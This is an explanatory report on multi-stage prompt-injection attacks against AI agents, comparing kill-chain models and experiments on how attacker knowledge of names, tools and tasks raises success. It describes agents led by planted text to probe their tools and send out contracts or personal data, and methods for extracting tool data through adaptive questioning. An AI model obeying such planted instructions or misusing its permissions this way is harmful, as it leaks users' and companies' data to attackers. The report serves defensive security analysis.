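# Multi-stage attack chains against AI agents and the role of reconnaissance

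## Agents, prompt injection and attacks in stages

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as mail, files, a web browser or a code runner, over several steps. In a multi-stage attack, or attack chain, later stages depend on what earlier ones achieved. An early stage may only gather information that helps the attacker choose or shape a later one, such as who uses the agent, which tools it can call or what instructions it runs under. Security engineers call this reconnaissance. Defenders need to know whether tests that give the attacker a single piece of text and no chance to react miss these chains, and whether the staged models used to defend ordinary computer networks help catch them.

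### How an agent works

Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop" (an LLM is a large language model). *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. When a user types a request, the software around the model, called the harness, puts it into a longer text, the prompt, and sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request that the harness run a tool with particular inputs, for example to list the files in a folder. If the model returns a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole text to the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a final answer for the user.

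Besides the user's request, the prompt includes the system prompt (standing instructions that normally come from whoever built or runs the agent) and descriptions of the available tools. These are followed by notes on the working environment and the conversation so far, including every earlier tool call and its result. In Codex, each message also has a role that sets how much weight its content should have, with system ranked highest, followed by developer, user and assistant. The whole prompt must fit into the context window, which is the most text the model can process in one call. One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so Codex replaces the conversation history with a shorter version when it grows too long.

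An agent loses whatever drops out of its context window unless it has written it down. An agent's memory consists of notes that it stores outside the window and reads back later, sometimes in a different session. Users of Claude's programming agent once had to ask for such notes, but newer versions save them automatically, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*. An agent can also hand work to sub-agents, which have their own context windows and return a summary.

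Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Anthropic introduced it in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools mid-conversation, and that the sandbox around Codex's own command-line tool does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits. An attacker can get text into an agent through tool results, stored notes and sub-agents' summaries, and so has reason to learn how the whole system is set up.

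### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model receives everything in its prompt as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) explain in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that system instructions, user requests and tool results differ only by the markers between them, and that nothing in the architecture keeps them apart. Old telephone networks had a similar weakness because they carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. According to Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), a redesign in the 1980s fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel.

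Language models have no separate channel for instructions, and they may never get one. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares the problem with SQL injection, a much older attack in which a database runs text that a visitor enters on a web page as a command. Programmers can rule out SQL injection with a form of query that never lets the database engine treat the visitor's text as a command. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so David C expects that developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection but perhaps never remove it. OpenAI holds a similar view, calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

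Developers train models to rank system prompts above user messages, and user messages above web pages. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) describes this ranking as a training objective, not an architectural guarantee. When the ranking fails, the model may have represented a text's source correctly and followed the text anyway, or it may have represented the source wrongly.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found evidence that style affects the role a model assigns to text more than role markers do. They wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in the markers of different roles and trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening. The passages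 of the model's own reasoning scored 85% on the classifier's measure of reasoning, 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with markers that assigned them to the user. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where role confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. This second result is a correlation, but it fits the first and explains why better labels alone have not fixed the problem. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise rates delimiters and role labels as useful but not a hard boundary.

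Prompt injection is text that exploits this weakness to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, which Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, date to September 2022, the attacker is the user and types the text. Indirect prompt injection followed in 2023. Here the attacker puts the text into a web page, an email or a document, and the agent reads it while working for somebody else. The user is now the victim, and one poisoned page can reach every user whose agent opens it. (Usage varies. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* keeps the term for text from a third party, which leaves out the direct form altogether, so figures from different publishers need not count the same thing.)

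In August 2026, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that ranks software risks, put prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications for the third year running. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement; recorded incidents remain relatively few, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026).

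### Steps, turns, retries and stages

Terms like "multi-step" and "multi-turn" have several different meanings in this literature, and confusing these meanings leads to wrong conclusions about what a test has shown.

A step is one pass through the agent's loop. A turn is one exchange between user and agent, from the request to the final message, and may contain many steps. An agent that makes two hundred tool calls to repair a program takes many steps, possibly all in one turn, even when there is no attack. An attacker who is also the user can spread an attack over many turns and shift the model's behaviour little by little. If the attacker has instead planted text in a web page, the victim is the one exchanging turns with the agent.

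An attacker who retries repeats the whole attempt from the beginning. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that works 5% of the time therefore has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty tries. This makes an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker reached the goal, hard to interpret without knowing how many tries each case allowed. An adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing how the target responds, which works better than blind repetition.

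A multi-stage attack does not require repeated attempts. Its later stages depend on the results of earlier ones, and without those results they fail or have to take another form. A whole chain can run within a single turn. The distinction between retrying and staging is not always sharp, because a retry becomes a stage when the attacker learns from a failed attempt what a tool can do and builds the next attempt on that knowledge. David C sees an opportunity for defenders here, since attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and failed tool calls could reveal the early stages.

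AgentDojo, the test environment that Hofer and colleagues used, simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a team chat. It combines ordinary tasks with malicious ones in more than 900 pairs. The agent works through a task with real tool calls, and the attacker's text sits at a fixed place in the data, such as the body of an email. After the run, a program checks whether the malicious action took place, for instance whether a payment went out. Although the agent may take many steps, this is a single-turn evaluation because the attacker gets one fixed input and cannot react to what the agent does.

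Hofer and colleagues added an automated attacker that adapts by rewriting its text between runs, but the text is still fixed within each run. They also assume, as cautious security researchers usually do, that the attacker already knows the agent's design, including its prompt templates and tools. This assumption suits a worst-case test, but it means the attacker starts with much of the information it would otherwise need reconnaissance to find.

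### Reconnaissance before and after entry

In the classic account of network intrusion, the attacker begins with reconnaissance, studying an organisation from outside to find a way in. An outsider may do the same before attacking an agent, by reading a company's help pages or questioning its public chatbot before planting any text. Brodt and colleagues use the term for a stage after entry in their model of "promptware", prompts engineered to behave like malware inside an application built on a language model. At this stage, the planted text makes the language model report on its own surroundings. The attacker may not know in advance which application will read the text.

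Reconnaissance can reveal facts about an agent's users and its tools, which help an attacker in different ways. Facts about the users help the attacker write something believable. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through a plausible story. To be plausible, the story has to fit the person's work. The tools determine how much damage is possible. OpenAI's engineers reason that an attacker needs both a way to influence the system and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending data to a stranger. A list of the agent's tools shows whether it has such a capability.

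An agent's hidden instructions may reveal which actions it takes without asking, and they sometimes contain secrets. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that OWASP's 2026 list has a category for this, "hidden context exposure". The model that runs the agent also matters, because attacks developed on one model do not always work on another. Those that Hofer and colleagues tuned on small open models did not carry over to OpenAI's GPT-5. If the agent passes its output to other agents, a planted instruction may spread to systems that the attacker could not reach directly.

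Attackers may not need much reconnaissance, and how much it helps them should be measured. Brodt and colleagues treat it as optional because an attacker who targets one well-known product can plan every step in advance. Hofer and colleagues add that the agent's prompt usually already contains the details an attack requires, such as the format of a tool call, so planted text can use them without the attacker learning them.

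### A mail assistant in three stages

Imagine an office whose mail assistant reads incoming messages, searches a shared drive and sends replies. The attacker is an outsider.

The first stage happens before any contact with the assistant. The attacker learns from public pages and an automatic reply that the office uses such an assistant and that a certain clerk deals with suppliers' invoices. The attacker then sends that clerk a message on a subject the clerk handles every day and includes text meant for the assistant.

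In the second stage, the clerk asks the assistant to go through the morning's mail. The planted text leads the assistant to check what it can access and do, and two facts enter its context: the drive holds supplier contracts, and the assistant can send mail outside the firm without approval. The contracts become the target and outgoing mail the way to extract them, a choice the attacker could not have made from outside.

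In the third stage, the assistant sends a contract to an outside address. This reveals the firm's prices and a supplier's bank details, which would help the attacker deceive the supplier next.

Reading a message, searching a drive and sending mail are all ordinary work for this assistant, so a check that judges each call by itself could pass all three even though the sequence looks odd. But the attack needs every stage to work. If the assistant had to ask the clerk before sending anything outside, the last stage could fail even if the first two had succeeded.

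OpenAI describes a real attack on ChatGPT, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that resembles the invented case. An email that looked like routine office business was written to make the assistant find an employee's name and address in the mailbox and pass them to an outside party. It worked in half of the tests, all of which used the same user request for thorough research across the day's mail. In *Understanding prompt injections*, OpenAI advises users not to give an agent very broad instructions over a mailbox, since these make it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. The attacker needed a good guess about the user's work but had fixed every step in advance, so the attack had no equivalent of the invented case's second stage, where the discovery decides the target.

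Public evidence on such chains comes from several kinds of work. Models of attack stages give defenders shared terms but no data on how often the stages occur. Controlled experiments measure how much an attacker gains from knowledge, or from more turns and attempts, under conditions the experimenters choose. Developers and government institutes publish evaluations of particular systems. Demonstrations against products prove that a chain is possible, but not that criminals have used it. Reports of observed attacks cover only those that someone noticed and made public. Detection studies test whether a monitor that reads a whole session catches attacks that checks on individual calls miss.

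## Kill-chain models and where they place reconnaissance

The kill chain came to AI security from *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011), a paper about espionage by email. It explains how the security team at Lockheed Martin, an American defence company, analysed intruders who repeatedly came back for military and commercial secrets. Researchers who study AI agents have since built their own versions, which reuse the old stage names. They disagree about where reconnaissance belongs, and its place in the chain determines who could notice it.

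### The intrusion kill chain of 2011

In American military doctrine, a kill chain is the series of steps by which a force finds a target, fixes its location, tracks it, chooses a weapon, engages it and assesses the result. A failure at any step interrupts the whole process. Hutchins and colleagues turned the idea around: they listed the attacker's steps, so that the defender becomes the one who interrupts. They thought that conventional incident response made two mistakes, because it began only after a break-in and assumed that a fixable flaw had caused it. Their seven stages are:

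1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets, for example by searching conference proceedings and mailing lists for email addresses and working relationships.
2. Weaponization: the attacker packs a remote-access program into a file together with an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw.
3. Delivery: the file reaches the target, usually as an email attachment, through a website or on a USB stick.
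4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, either because of the flaw or because a user starts it.
5. Installation: the code sets up a backdoor so that the attacker can stay.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts the attacker's server, which gives the attacker manual control.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker does what the intrusion was for, typically collecting data and sending it out.

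The attacker has to complete every stage to reach the goal, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". Hutchins and colleagues drew up a grid of the seven stages against six kinds of response (detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy) so that a company could see where it had no defence. They filled in only two cells for reconnaissance, with web analytics to detect it and firewall rules to deny it. MITRE (2012), an American non-profit research organisation, suggested searching open sources for early signs of an attempted attack.

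Their case study shows how little defenders saw of reconnaissance. On 3 March 2009, five Lockheed Martin employees received an email about an aerospace conference with an infected PDF attached. Inside the PDF, analysts found a harmless document identical to one on the conference organiser's website. Only then, after the email had been delivered, could they infer that the attacker had visited the site for reconnaissance. A second email came from the same sender the next day. The third, on 23 March, had a new sender, new recipients and an attachment about celebrities, and it exploited a PowerPoint flaw that neither Microsoft nor the defenders knew of. But it carried the same backdoor as the first two and came through the same network address as the second, so the defenders recognised and stopped it.

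The third email is good evidence that reused parts can reveal an attack whose main weapon is new. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens, because Hutchins and colleagues chose the case to illustrate their method, and intrusions that nobody noticed could not have become case studies.

### From an ordered chain to a catalogue

In 2013 MITRE began ATT&CK, a different kind of model that catalogues what attackers do. MITRE compiles it mainly from public threat intelligence and incident reports. It separates tactics, the reasons for an action (such as getting hold of passwords), from techniques, the ways of achieving them. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the tactics have no order and may not all occur in one intrusion, because attackers change their goals as they go. MITRE considers ATT&CK complementary to the kill chain, which describes an attacker's aims at a higher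 level. MITRE has also begun adding AI-focused techniques, which its *Updates* (2026) lists among the additions of October 2026.

If the tactics have no fixed order and an intrusion can skip any of them, blocking one no longer guarantees that the intrusion fails. Defenders can still use the catalogue to check which techniques would go undetected.

MITRE maintains a separate catalogue for AI systems, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems). The July release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, two of which cover gathering information about a target. Both have counterparts in ATT&CK. In Reconnaissance, the attacker collects information to plan future operations. In Discovery, an attacker who already has a foothold explores the surrounding environment and what they can control. In May 2026, PromptRiskDB's *Reconnaissance* and *Discovery* pages, which republish ATLAS data, listed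 eight and nine techniques respectively.

The reconnaissance techniques include reading an organisation's research papers and technical blogs to learn how it uses AI, and looking up known weaknesses of the kind of model it runs. MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets* adds finding out which documents a system retrieves and puts into its prompts, since an attacker could then try to poison those documents. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the practice of looking up documents for the model to use.)

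Discovery covers the agent itself. In MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, the attacker learns which tools and services an agent has, from a dashboard, from its configuration files or by asking it. MITRE's *Embedded Knowledge* covers the data sources an agent can reach, which may hold customer records or passwords. Attackers can learn some of this without breaking in. MITRE's *AI Agent Configuration* describes attackers who use publicly accessible configuration files to learn what an agent can do.

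Reconnaissance and Discovery are easy to tell apart when entering a network is a definite event, but the boundary is less clear with agents. An attacker can find out which documents an assistant uses by reading public documentation or by talking to the assistant, and PromptRiskDB's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets* shows that MITRE files both under Reconnaissance. Asking an agent about its tools, however, belongs to Discovery. A company with a public chatbot would see both as questions from the same outsider in the same log. Much of the disagreement between the models below arises because one group calls reconnaissance what another would call discovery.

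MITRE has also looked for an alternative to fixed stages. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how analysts mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that works without continuous human oversight, to ATLAS techniques. They charted how the attacks unfolded and looked for chokepoints, the techniques that attackers rely on. Blocking a chokepoint stops every attack that has to pass through it, whatever the order of the other steps. This keeps the useful part of the 2011 claim, that blocking one step can stop an attack, but analysts have to identify the chokepoints from real incidents rather than from a diagram.

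### The seven promptware stages

Brodt and colleagues went back to an ordered chain for promptware. Like the 2011 kill chain, theirs has seven stages, but only command and control and the final actions keep their names and roughly their positions.

Initial access is prompt injection, direct or indirect, and is complete once the attacker's text is in the model's context window. The next stage is privilege escalation, which in ordinary computing means gaining the rights of a more powerful account. Language models have no such accounts, so Brodt and colleagues apply the term to jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something it was trained, or instructed in its system prompt, to refuse.

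In the third stage, reconnaissance, the planted text makes the model examine its own context for files, other agents it could call, places where text could be stored, and harmful actions it could take. In the fourth stage, persistence, the text survives beyond a single response. It may stay in an email or document and return only if the application retrieves it, or it may be stored in a memory that the application adds to every conversation, which makes its return certain.

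In the fifth stage, command and control, the application keeps fetching new instructions from the internet, so the attacker can change the plan after entry. Lateral movement then spreads the attack to other agents, applications or users, for instance when a mail assistant copies the planted text into the messages it writes. The last stage, actions on objective, can include stealing data, making payments, operating devices in a home or running the attacker's code. The chain has no stage for writing the planted text, a step Hutchins and colleagues would presumably have counted as weaponization.

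Reconnaissance moves from first to third because the planted text and the model that reads it now do the work a person did in the 2011 kill chain. Brodt and colleagues add in a Lawfare essay that the stage depends entirely on how well the victim's model can reason about its context. A more capable model would presumably do the attacker's reconnaissance better.

Reconnaissance, which they treat as optional, is rare in their own material. Neither of the two attacks described in the essay included it. One used a calendar invitation to reach Google's assistant, and in the other an email spread itself through mail assistants. Only one of the 36 studies and incidents in the paper's table has an entry in the reconnaissance column. Researchers who choose their target in advance have little need for reconnaissance, so their demonstrations may well include less of it than attacks on unfamiliar systems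 would need.

### Two models that put reconnaissance first

*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) covers attacks on assistants that search a company's documents and emails. The main attacker is someone who can question the assistant, such as an employee without clearance for a certain file. The paper divides an attack into reconnaissance, exploitation and exfiltration phases, which may overlap. During reconnaissance, the attacker uses early questions to test how the assistant guards the secret and to pick up hints about it, such as its format or the name of the file that holds it.

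They also give a formal account. Let *S* be the secret and *H*(*S*) the attacker's uncertainty about it in bits. After *T* answers *O*₁, …, *O*_T, the attacker has gained

*I*(*S*; *O*₁, …, *O*_T) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *O*₁, …, *O*_T),

which is the uncertainty at the start minus what remains. A nine-digit code in which every digit is equally likely has log₂(10⁹), or about 30, bits of uncertainty. An attacker who learns that the first digit is either 4 or 7 has gained about 2.3 of them. On this measure an early question and a late one do the same job, and nothing in the mathematics marks the point where reconnaissance ends and exploitation begins. If each answer gives away at most *ℓ* bits, the attacker needs at least *H*(*S*)/*ℓ* questions, however they are divided into phases.

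This order suits an attacker who talks to the assistant better than one who plants text for it to read. Balashov and colleagues treat a poisoned email as a form of exploitation and point out that its sender needs no access to the assistant. A sender without that access cannot begin by questioning the assistant.

In *ChainWatch*, Narayan, Jyoti and Singh (2026) propose a six-stage chain for agents that get their tools through MCP: reconnaissance, trust building, injection, escalation, lateral movement and exfiltration. The chain is part of their design for a detector that they have not yet built. They present it as an extension of the promptware chain, with two stages added before injection. In reconnaissance, the attacker probes the available tools, and in trust building, a run of harmless calls establishes a normal-looking pattern. They also list signs of each stage that a monitor could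 look for. For reconnaissance, these are requests for the list of tools, calls with few parameters and quick sampling of one tool after another.

One of Narayan and colleagues' worked examples shows a problem with putting reconnaissance before injection. An attacker plants instructions in a public issue (a problem report) on GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, and a developer's agent later reads it. They label the agent's first call, which lists the developer's repositories, as reconnaissance, and the next call, which opens the issue, as injection. But the attacker's text had not yet reached the agent when it listed the repositories. The agent was presumably doing what the developer had asked, and the attacker had learned nothing, so the label describes how the call looks in a log. In another of their examples, the attacker sends the requests directly, as a user would,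 and there a first call that checks an account can be reconnaissance.

### Who could observe reconnaissance

The order of the stages determines where traces of reconnaissance would appear. The last column of the table draws out what each model implies.

| Model | Place of reconnaissance | Who gathers the information | Who could observe it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion kill chain (Hutchins and colleagues) | First, before any contact with the network | The attacker | Owners of the websites the attacker visits, at the time; the target mostly afterwards, from traces in the delivered file |
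| ATLAS (MITRE) | No fixed place: Reconnaissance for planning, Discovery after a foothold | The attacker, sometimes by asking the agent | Outside websites for public research; the agent's operator for questions to the agent |
| Promptware (Brodt and colleagues) | Third, after injection and jailbreaking; optional | The victim's own model | The agent's operator, during the run, if it leaves tool calls or readable reasoning |
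| Enterprise assistants (Balashov and colleagues) | First | The attacker, through early questions | The company that runs the assistant, several turns before the secret is out |
| MCP agents (Narayan and colleagues) | First, before injection | The attacker, or an agent on ordinary work | A monitor between the agent and its MCP servers, call by call |

An operator can see these traces only if it has set up logging. Narayan and colleagues point out that the MCP specification does not require anyone to log tool calls.

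Critics of the 2011 model objected early on that its first stages take place outside the defended network, where the target can do little about them. This objection is much weaker when the victim's own agent carries out the reconnaissance, because the operator controls the systems where it happens. So far, defenders have made little use of this opportunity. Brodt and colleagues list "constraining reconnaissance" among the ways to break the chain in their Lawfare essay, but when they reviewed defences for their paper, they found none aimed at that stage. PromptRiskDB's ATLAS data likewise shows no mitigation for one technique, finding out which documents a system retrieves.

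Some measures against other stages would also reduce what an attacker can learn through reconnaissance. MITRE recommends separating an agent's components, so that one exposed service does not reveal the rest, and testing whether an application leaks its instructions or tool definitions. Brodt and colleagues list restricting an agent to the tools its current task needs as a defence against lateral movement, and this restriction also reduces what the agent can reveal.

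Critics also objected that the 2011 model encouraged companies to concentrate on malware and the network perimeter, and that it did not fit insiders, who are already inside that perimeter. In 2017 Paul Pols answered some of this criticism with the Unified Kill Chain, which combines the Lockheed Martin model with ATT&CK in 18 phases that cover activity inside and outside the network. The objection about insiders applies especially to agents, because an agent that follows planted instructions uses access its owner gave it, much as a dishonest employee would. The main attacker that Balashov and colleagues consider may be an actual employee.

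### Does an attack need every stage?

Stopping any one stage is enough to stop an attack only if every stage is necessary. Suppose a defender stops each stage 30% of the time, independently. An attack that must pass seven stages then succeeds about 8% of the time (0.7⁷). An attack that needs only three of them succeeds 34% of the time, and defenses at the other four don't affect it.

The promptware stages mostly fail this test. Brodt and colleagues write that attackers may skip or combine them, and none of the attacks in their table went through all seven. The only firm dependency they describe between the middle stages is that command and control requires persistence. Injection alone can be enough when the attacker plants a request for something the model would do anyway. None of Narayan and colleagues' five worked examples goes through all six MCP stages either.

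McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, argues that "privilege escalation" covers two things: getting past a model's refusals (jailbreaking), and making an agent misuse permissions it already has, which may involve no refusal. McHugh puts EchoLeak, a 2025 attack that extracted data from Microsoft's office assistant, mainly in the second group. An agent that is already allowed to send mail can be made to send another message without being jailbroken, so better refusal training might not stop such an attack.

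That leaves two stages that every promptware attack needs: the attacker's text has to get in, and something harmful has to happen. The essay tells defenders to assume the first will occur. The claim that breaking one stage is enough therefore holds reliably only for the final action. Breaking a stage in between stops only the attacks that need that stage.

### Do the stages come in order?

Because the stages in the 2011 model followed a fixed order, analysts who detected an intrusion at one stage could assume that the earlier stages had succeeded and look for evidence of them, such as the aerospace document inside the infected PDF. Analysts can't assume this when stages are optional. If an agent sends a contract to a stranger, the injected text may have made it search for something valuable first, or the attacker may have named the file in advance.

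Agents also make it easy to mix the stages. An agent reads a result, acts on it, reads another and changes course, so an attack may return to reconnaissance after every action. Narayan and colleagues' design allows for this by giving backward moves a small probability. McHugh goes further and treats reconnaissance as a kind of payload, one of the actions an attacker may request through injected text. His scheme records the goals of each attack as an ordered list, because later steps sometimes depend on earlier ones. The order therefore has to be established for each attack, which is less convenient than using a fixed chain but probably closer to how agents behave.

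### Is there a gap in which to act?

The three emails described by Hutchins and colleagues arrived over twenty days, so analysts had time to learn from the first two, which helped them stop the third. By contrast, an attack on an agent can go from entry to harm within one turn, so any defence during the attack has to be automatic.

How many chances a defender gets to stop the attack depends on where the information is. If planted text sends the agent to search a shared drive, the software around the model has to run the search, and a monitor could block the call or inspect the results. But the descriptions of the agent's tools are already in the prompt, so a model can work out what it is able to do and choose a harmful action in one response, without calling a tool first. Injection, jailbreaking and reconnaissance then leave no separate events, except perhaps in the model's written reasoning,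 if the operator can read it. The defender's only chance is the tool call that follows. Even that may be missing when the reply itself carries the data, as in EchoLeak, where according to Balashov and colleagues the user's own browser passed the data on when it displayed the reply.

Counting stages can therefore exaggerate the number of opportunities to intervene. The calculation above also assumes that the stages are independent, which is doubtful when one model takes all the steps. If the model has treated the planted text as an instruction, it may well follow the next step too. A chain of separate tool calls, like the one in the invented mail assistant example, offers more places to intervene, and the analogy with network intrusion is strongest for chains of this kind.

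### Do attackers repeat themselves?

Hutchins and colleagues also assumed that intruders reuse tools and servers because replacing them is expensive, and that each reused part helps the defender recognise the next attempt. Planted text is far easier to change than a backdoor. McHugh observes that a model can turn many different wordings into the same action, and recommends that analysts label attacks by the tool or effect the attacker wants. Damianakis and Psounis (2026) likewise note in *SoK* that attackers can change the topic, the channel and much of the wording while building the injection the same way.

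They do find repetition at that deeper level. They report that most of the thousands of recorded injections they sorted combine several techniques drawn from only a few underlying mechanisms. So the 2011 argument partly holds, but a defender who stores and blocks known phrases is looking for the part that is easiest for an attacker to replace. The address where stolen data is sent may be a better clue, as a network address was in 2009.

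### What a model of stages can and cannot tell a defender

Brodt and colleagues anticipate most of these objections. They offer their model as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy", and do not claim that it captures every attack or has sharp boundaries. This is a fair answer to complaints about order and completeness, but it gives up the guarantee that made the 2011 model attractive, because breaking one stage may not stop attackers who can skip or merge stages.

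The kill chain is still useful for asking whether outside text can reach a particular application, and whether the application keeps memories, fetches instructions from the internet, or passes its output to other agents. Brodt and colleagues argue that an application with no means of persistence or lateral movement and no high-impact actions carries less risk than one that allows all seven stages, even if both are open to injection. Their argument does not depend on every attack using every stage.

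Stages are only one way to classify these attacks. Damianakis and Psounis found more than a dozen earlier taxonomies, organised by criteria such as delivery route, the attacker's knowledge or the kind of harm. They report that standards bodies' schemes share little beyond the distinction between direct and indirect injection. Two analysts using different schemes can therefore describe the same incident correctly but produce records that can't be combined.

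None of these schemes measures how often attackers use a technique. ATLAS comes closest, labeling each technique by the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels: "feasible" if the technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. A technique used in one incident gets the same label as one used in a thousand. In the July 2026 data, searching preprint repositories for information about a target is "demonstrated", while searching journals is only "feasible". That difference reflects the evidence MITRE has, not which source attackers prefer.

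Sources differ on how much it matters when an attacker gets an agent to list its tools. OpenClaw's threat model covers this under *Discovery (AML.TA0008)*, where it records no specific defence and rates the remaining risk as low. Narayan and colleagues treat much the same behaviour as an early warning of an attack. Both could be right, since a list of tools may do little damage by itself and still help an attacker choose the next step. How much it helps depends on what the attacker could have guessed without it, so measuring the benefit requires comparing attacks made with and without the list.

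## Experiments on what an attacker gains by knowing the target

An experimenter can measure the value of reconnaissance by running the same attack twice and changing only what the attacker knows, which researchers call an ablation. Few published experiments do quite this. Several also give the better-informed attacker a different goal or a different way of searching for an attack, so it is hard to tell how much the knowledge itself helped. So far, knowing names seems to help an attacker a little, and knowing the agent's tools somewhat more. Knowing the user's task may help a great deal, but the evidence for that is the hardest to interpret.

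### Names

In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) attacked a simulated banking agent from AgentDojo, with 11 tools and 16 user tasks such as paying a bill. They planted text instructing the agent to email personal data it had seen during the task to an outside address. The attack succeeded about 20% of the time on most of the six models they tested, which included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-4.

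The 2024 paper that introduced AgentDojo includes an ablation on GPT-4o that tests whether an attacker gains from knowing the names of the user and the model. The planted text posed as a message from the user to the model, and the versions differed only in whether they named either one and whether the names were correct.

| Names in the planted text | Success rate | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
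| None | 12.69% | |
| Wrong user | 11.1% | −1.59 |
| Wrong model | 11.1% | −1.59 |
| Right user | 15.8% | +3.11 |
| Right model | 14.25% | +1.56 |
| Both right | 16.79% | +4.1 |

The attack succeeded about a third more often when it used the correct names of both the user and the model than when it used neither. A wrong name made the attack less likely to succeed than no name at all. Taken at face value, the figures imply that guessing the user's name helps the attacker only if the guess is right more than about a third of the time, and guessing the model's name only if it is right more than half the time.

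But the differences are too small to rely on. The table doesn't include the number of cases or confidence intervals. In their main experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues paired the 16 tasks with four malicious requests, for 64 cases. If the ablation used the same 64, each case accounts for about 1.6 percentage points, so the attacker succeeded in one fewer case with a wrong name and about three more with two right names. Even if names made no difference, three changed outcomes would all go the same way a quarter of the time.

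Two other details make the result less certain. In the same paper's tests of defences, attacks on GPT-4o without any defence succeed 7.8% of the time, less than half the 16.79% in the ablation, so the ablation may have used other cases. The ablation also treats "Sam" as the user's correct name, while the system prompt printed in the paper gives the name as Emma Johnson. If the agent ran under that prompt, the 3-point gain can't have come from knowing who the user was.

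Success depended far more on what the attacker asked for than on the names. Requests that left out the password succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while requests for the password alone failed every time against every model except Llama-4. An attacker would therefore gain more from knowing what a model refuses to reveal than from knowing the names. Those refusals are probably the same for most of the model's users, so an attacker may be able to learn them without studying the particular victim.

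### The agent's other tools

*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a clean test of what an attacker gains from having an agent's tool list. The attacker planted nothing and asked the agent ordinary questions to try to copy the data behind one of its tools, such as a collection of medical consultations. The agent ran on Gemini-3-Flash and had ten tools. Two of them resembled the target, so the agent could easily send a question to the wrong one. The attacker saw only the final answers and had 200 questions to recover 200 records.

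The attacker recovered an average of 74.3% of the records across six datasets when it had rough descriptions of the other tools, without their names or parameters. When it had no descriptions and made up plausible ones, it recovered 66.3% on average.

Eight points is a modest gain, which shows that an attacker can replace much of a tool list by guessing. The choice of method mattered more. The best of the older methods that Zang and colleagues adapted for comparison recovered 47.0% with the descriptions and 42.2% without them, so the new method did much better without the descriptions than the older one did with them. But the attacker knew roughly what the target tool was for, with or without the descriptions, so the experiment doesn't show how well an attacker would do who first had to find out that the tool existed.

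Attackers gained much less from poor information. Zang and colleagues degraded the descriptions in three of the collections by shortening them, or by deleting or replacing 30% of their words. In the most severe case, recovery fell from 71.7% to 53.0% for the attacker who had descriptions of all the tools, and from 65.3% to 52.3% for the attacker who had only the target's. With descriptions this poor, knowing about the other tools made almost no difference.

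Removing parts of the attack showed how much each contributed. Without its two main components, the attack recovered 16.7% of the records on average. Using tool descriptions to aim the questions raised this to 29.0%, and using earlier answers to choose later questions raised it to 56.7%. With both, it reached 68.7%. Learning from the answers added about 40 points whether or not the attacker also aimed its questions. Without aiming, the recovered text matched the originals poorly, scoring 24% against 80% for the full attack.

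Most of the useful information in this experiment came from the agent itself after the attack had begun. An attacker could not have collected it in advance from a company's public pages. This supports the view that reconnaissance against agents can continue throughout the attack.

### Learning a secret one answer at a time

Balashov and colleagues build a whole attack on this kind of learning. Their formula for what a series of answers reveals about a secret *S* also gives a rule for choosing the next question. After the answers *o*₁, …, *o*_(t−1), the attacker picks the question *q* with the largest expected gain in information:

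*q*_t = arg max over *q* of *I*(*S*; *O*_t | *o*₁, …, *o*_(t−1), *q*).

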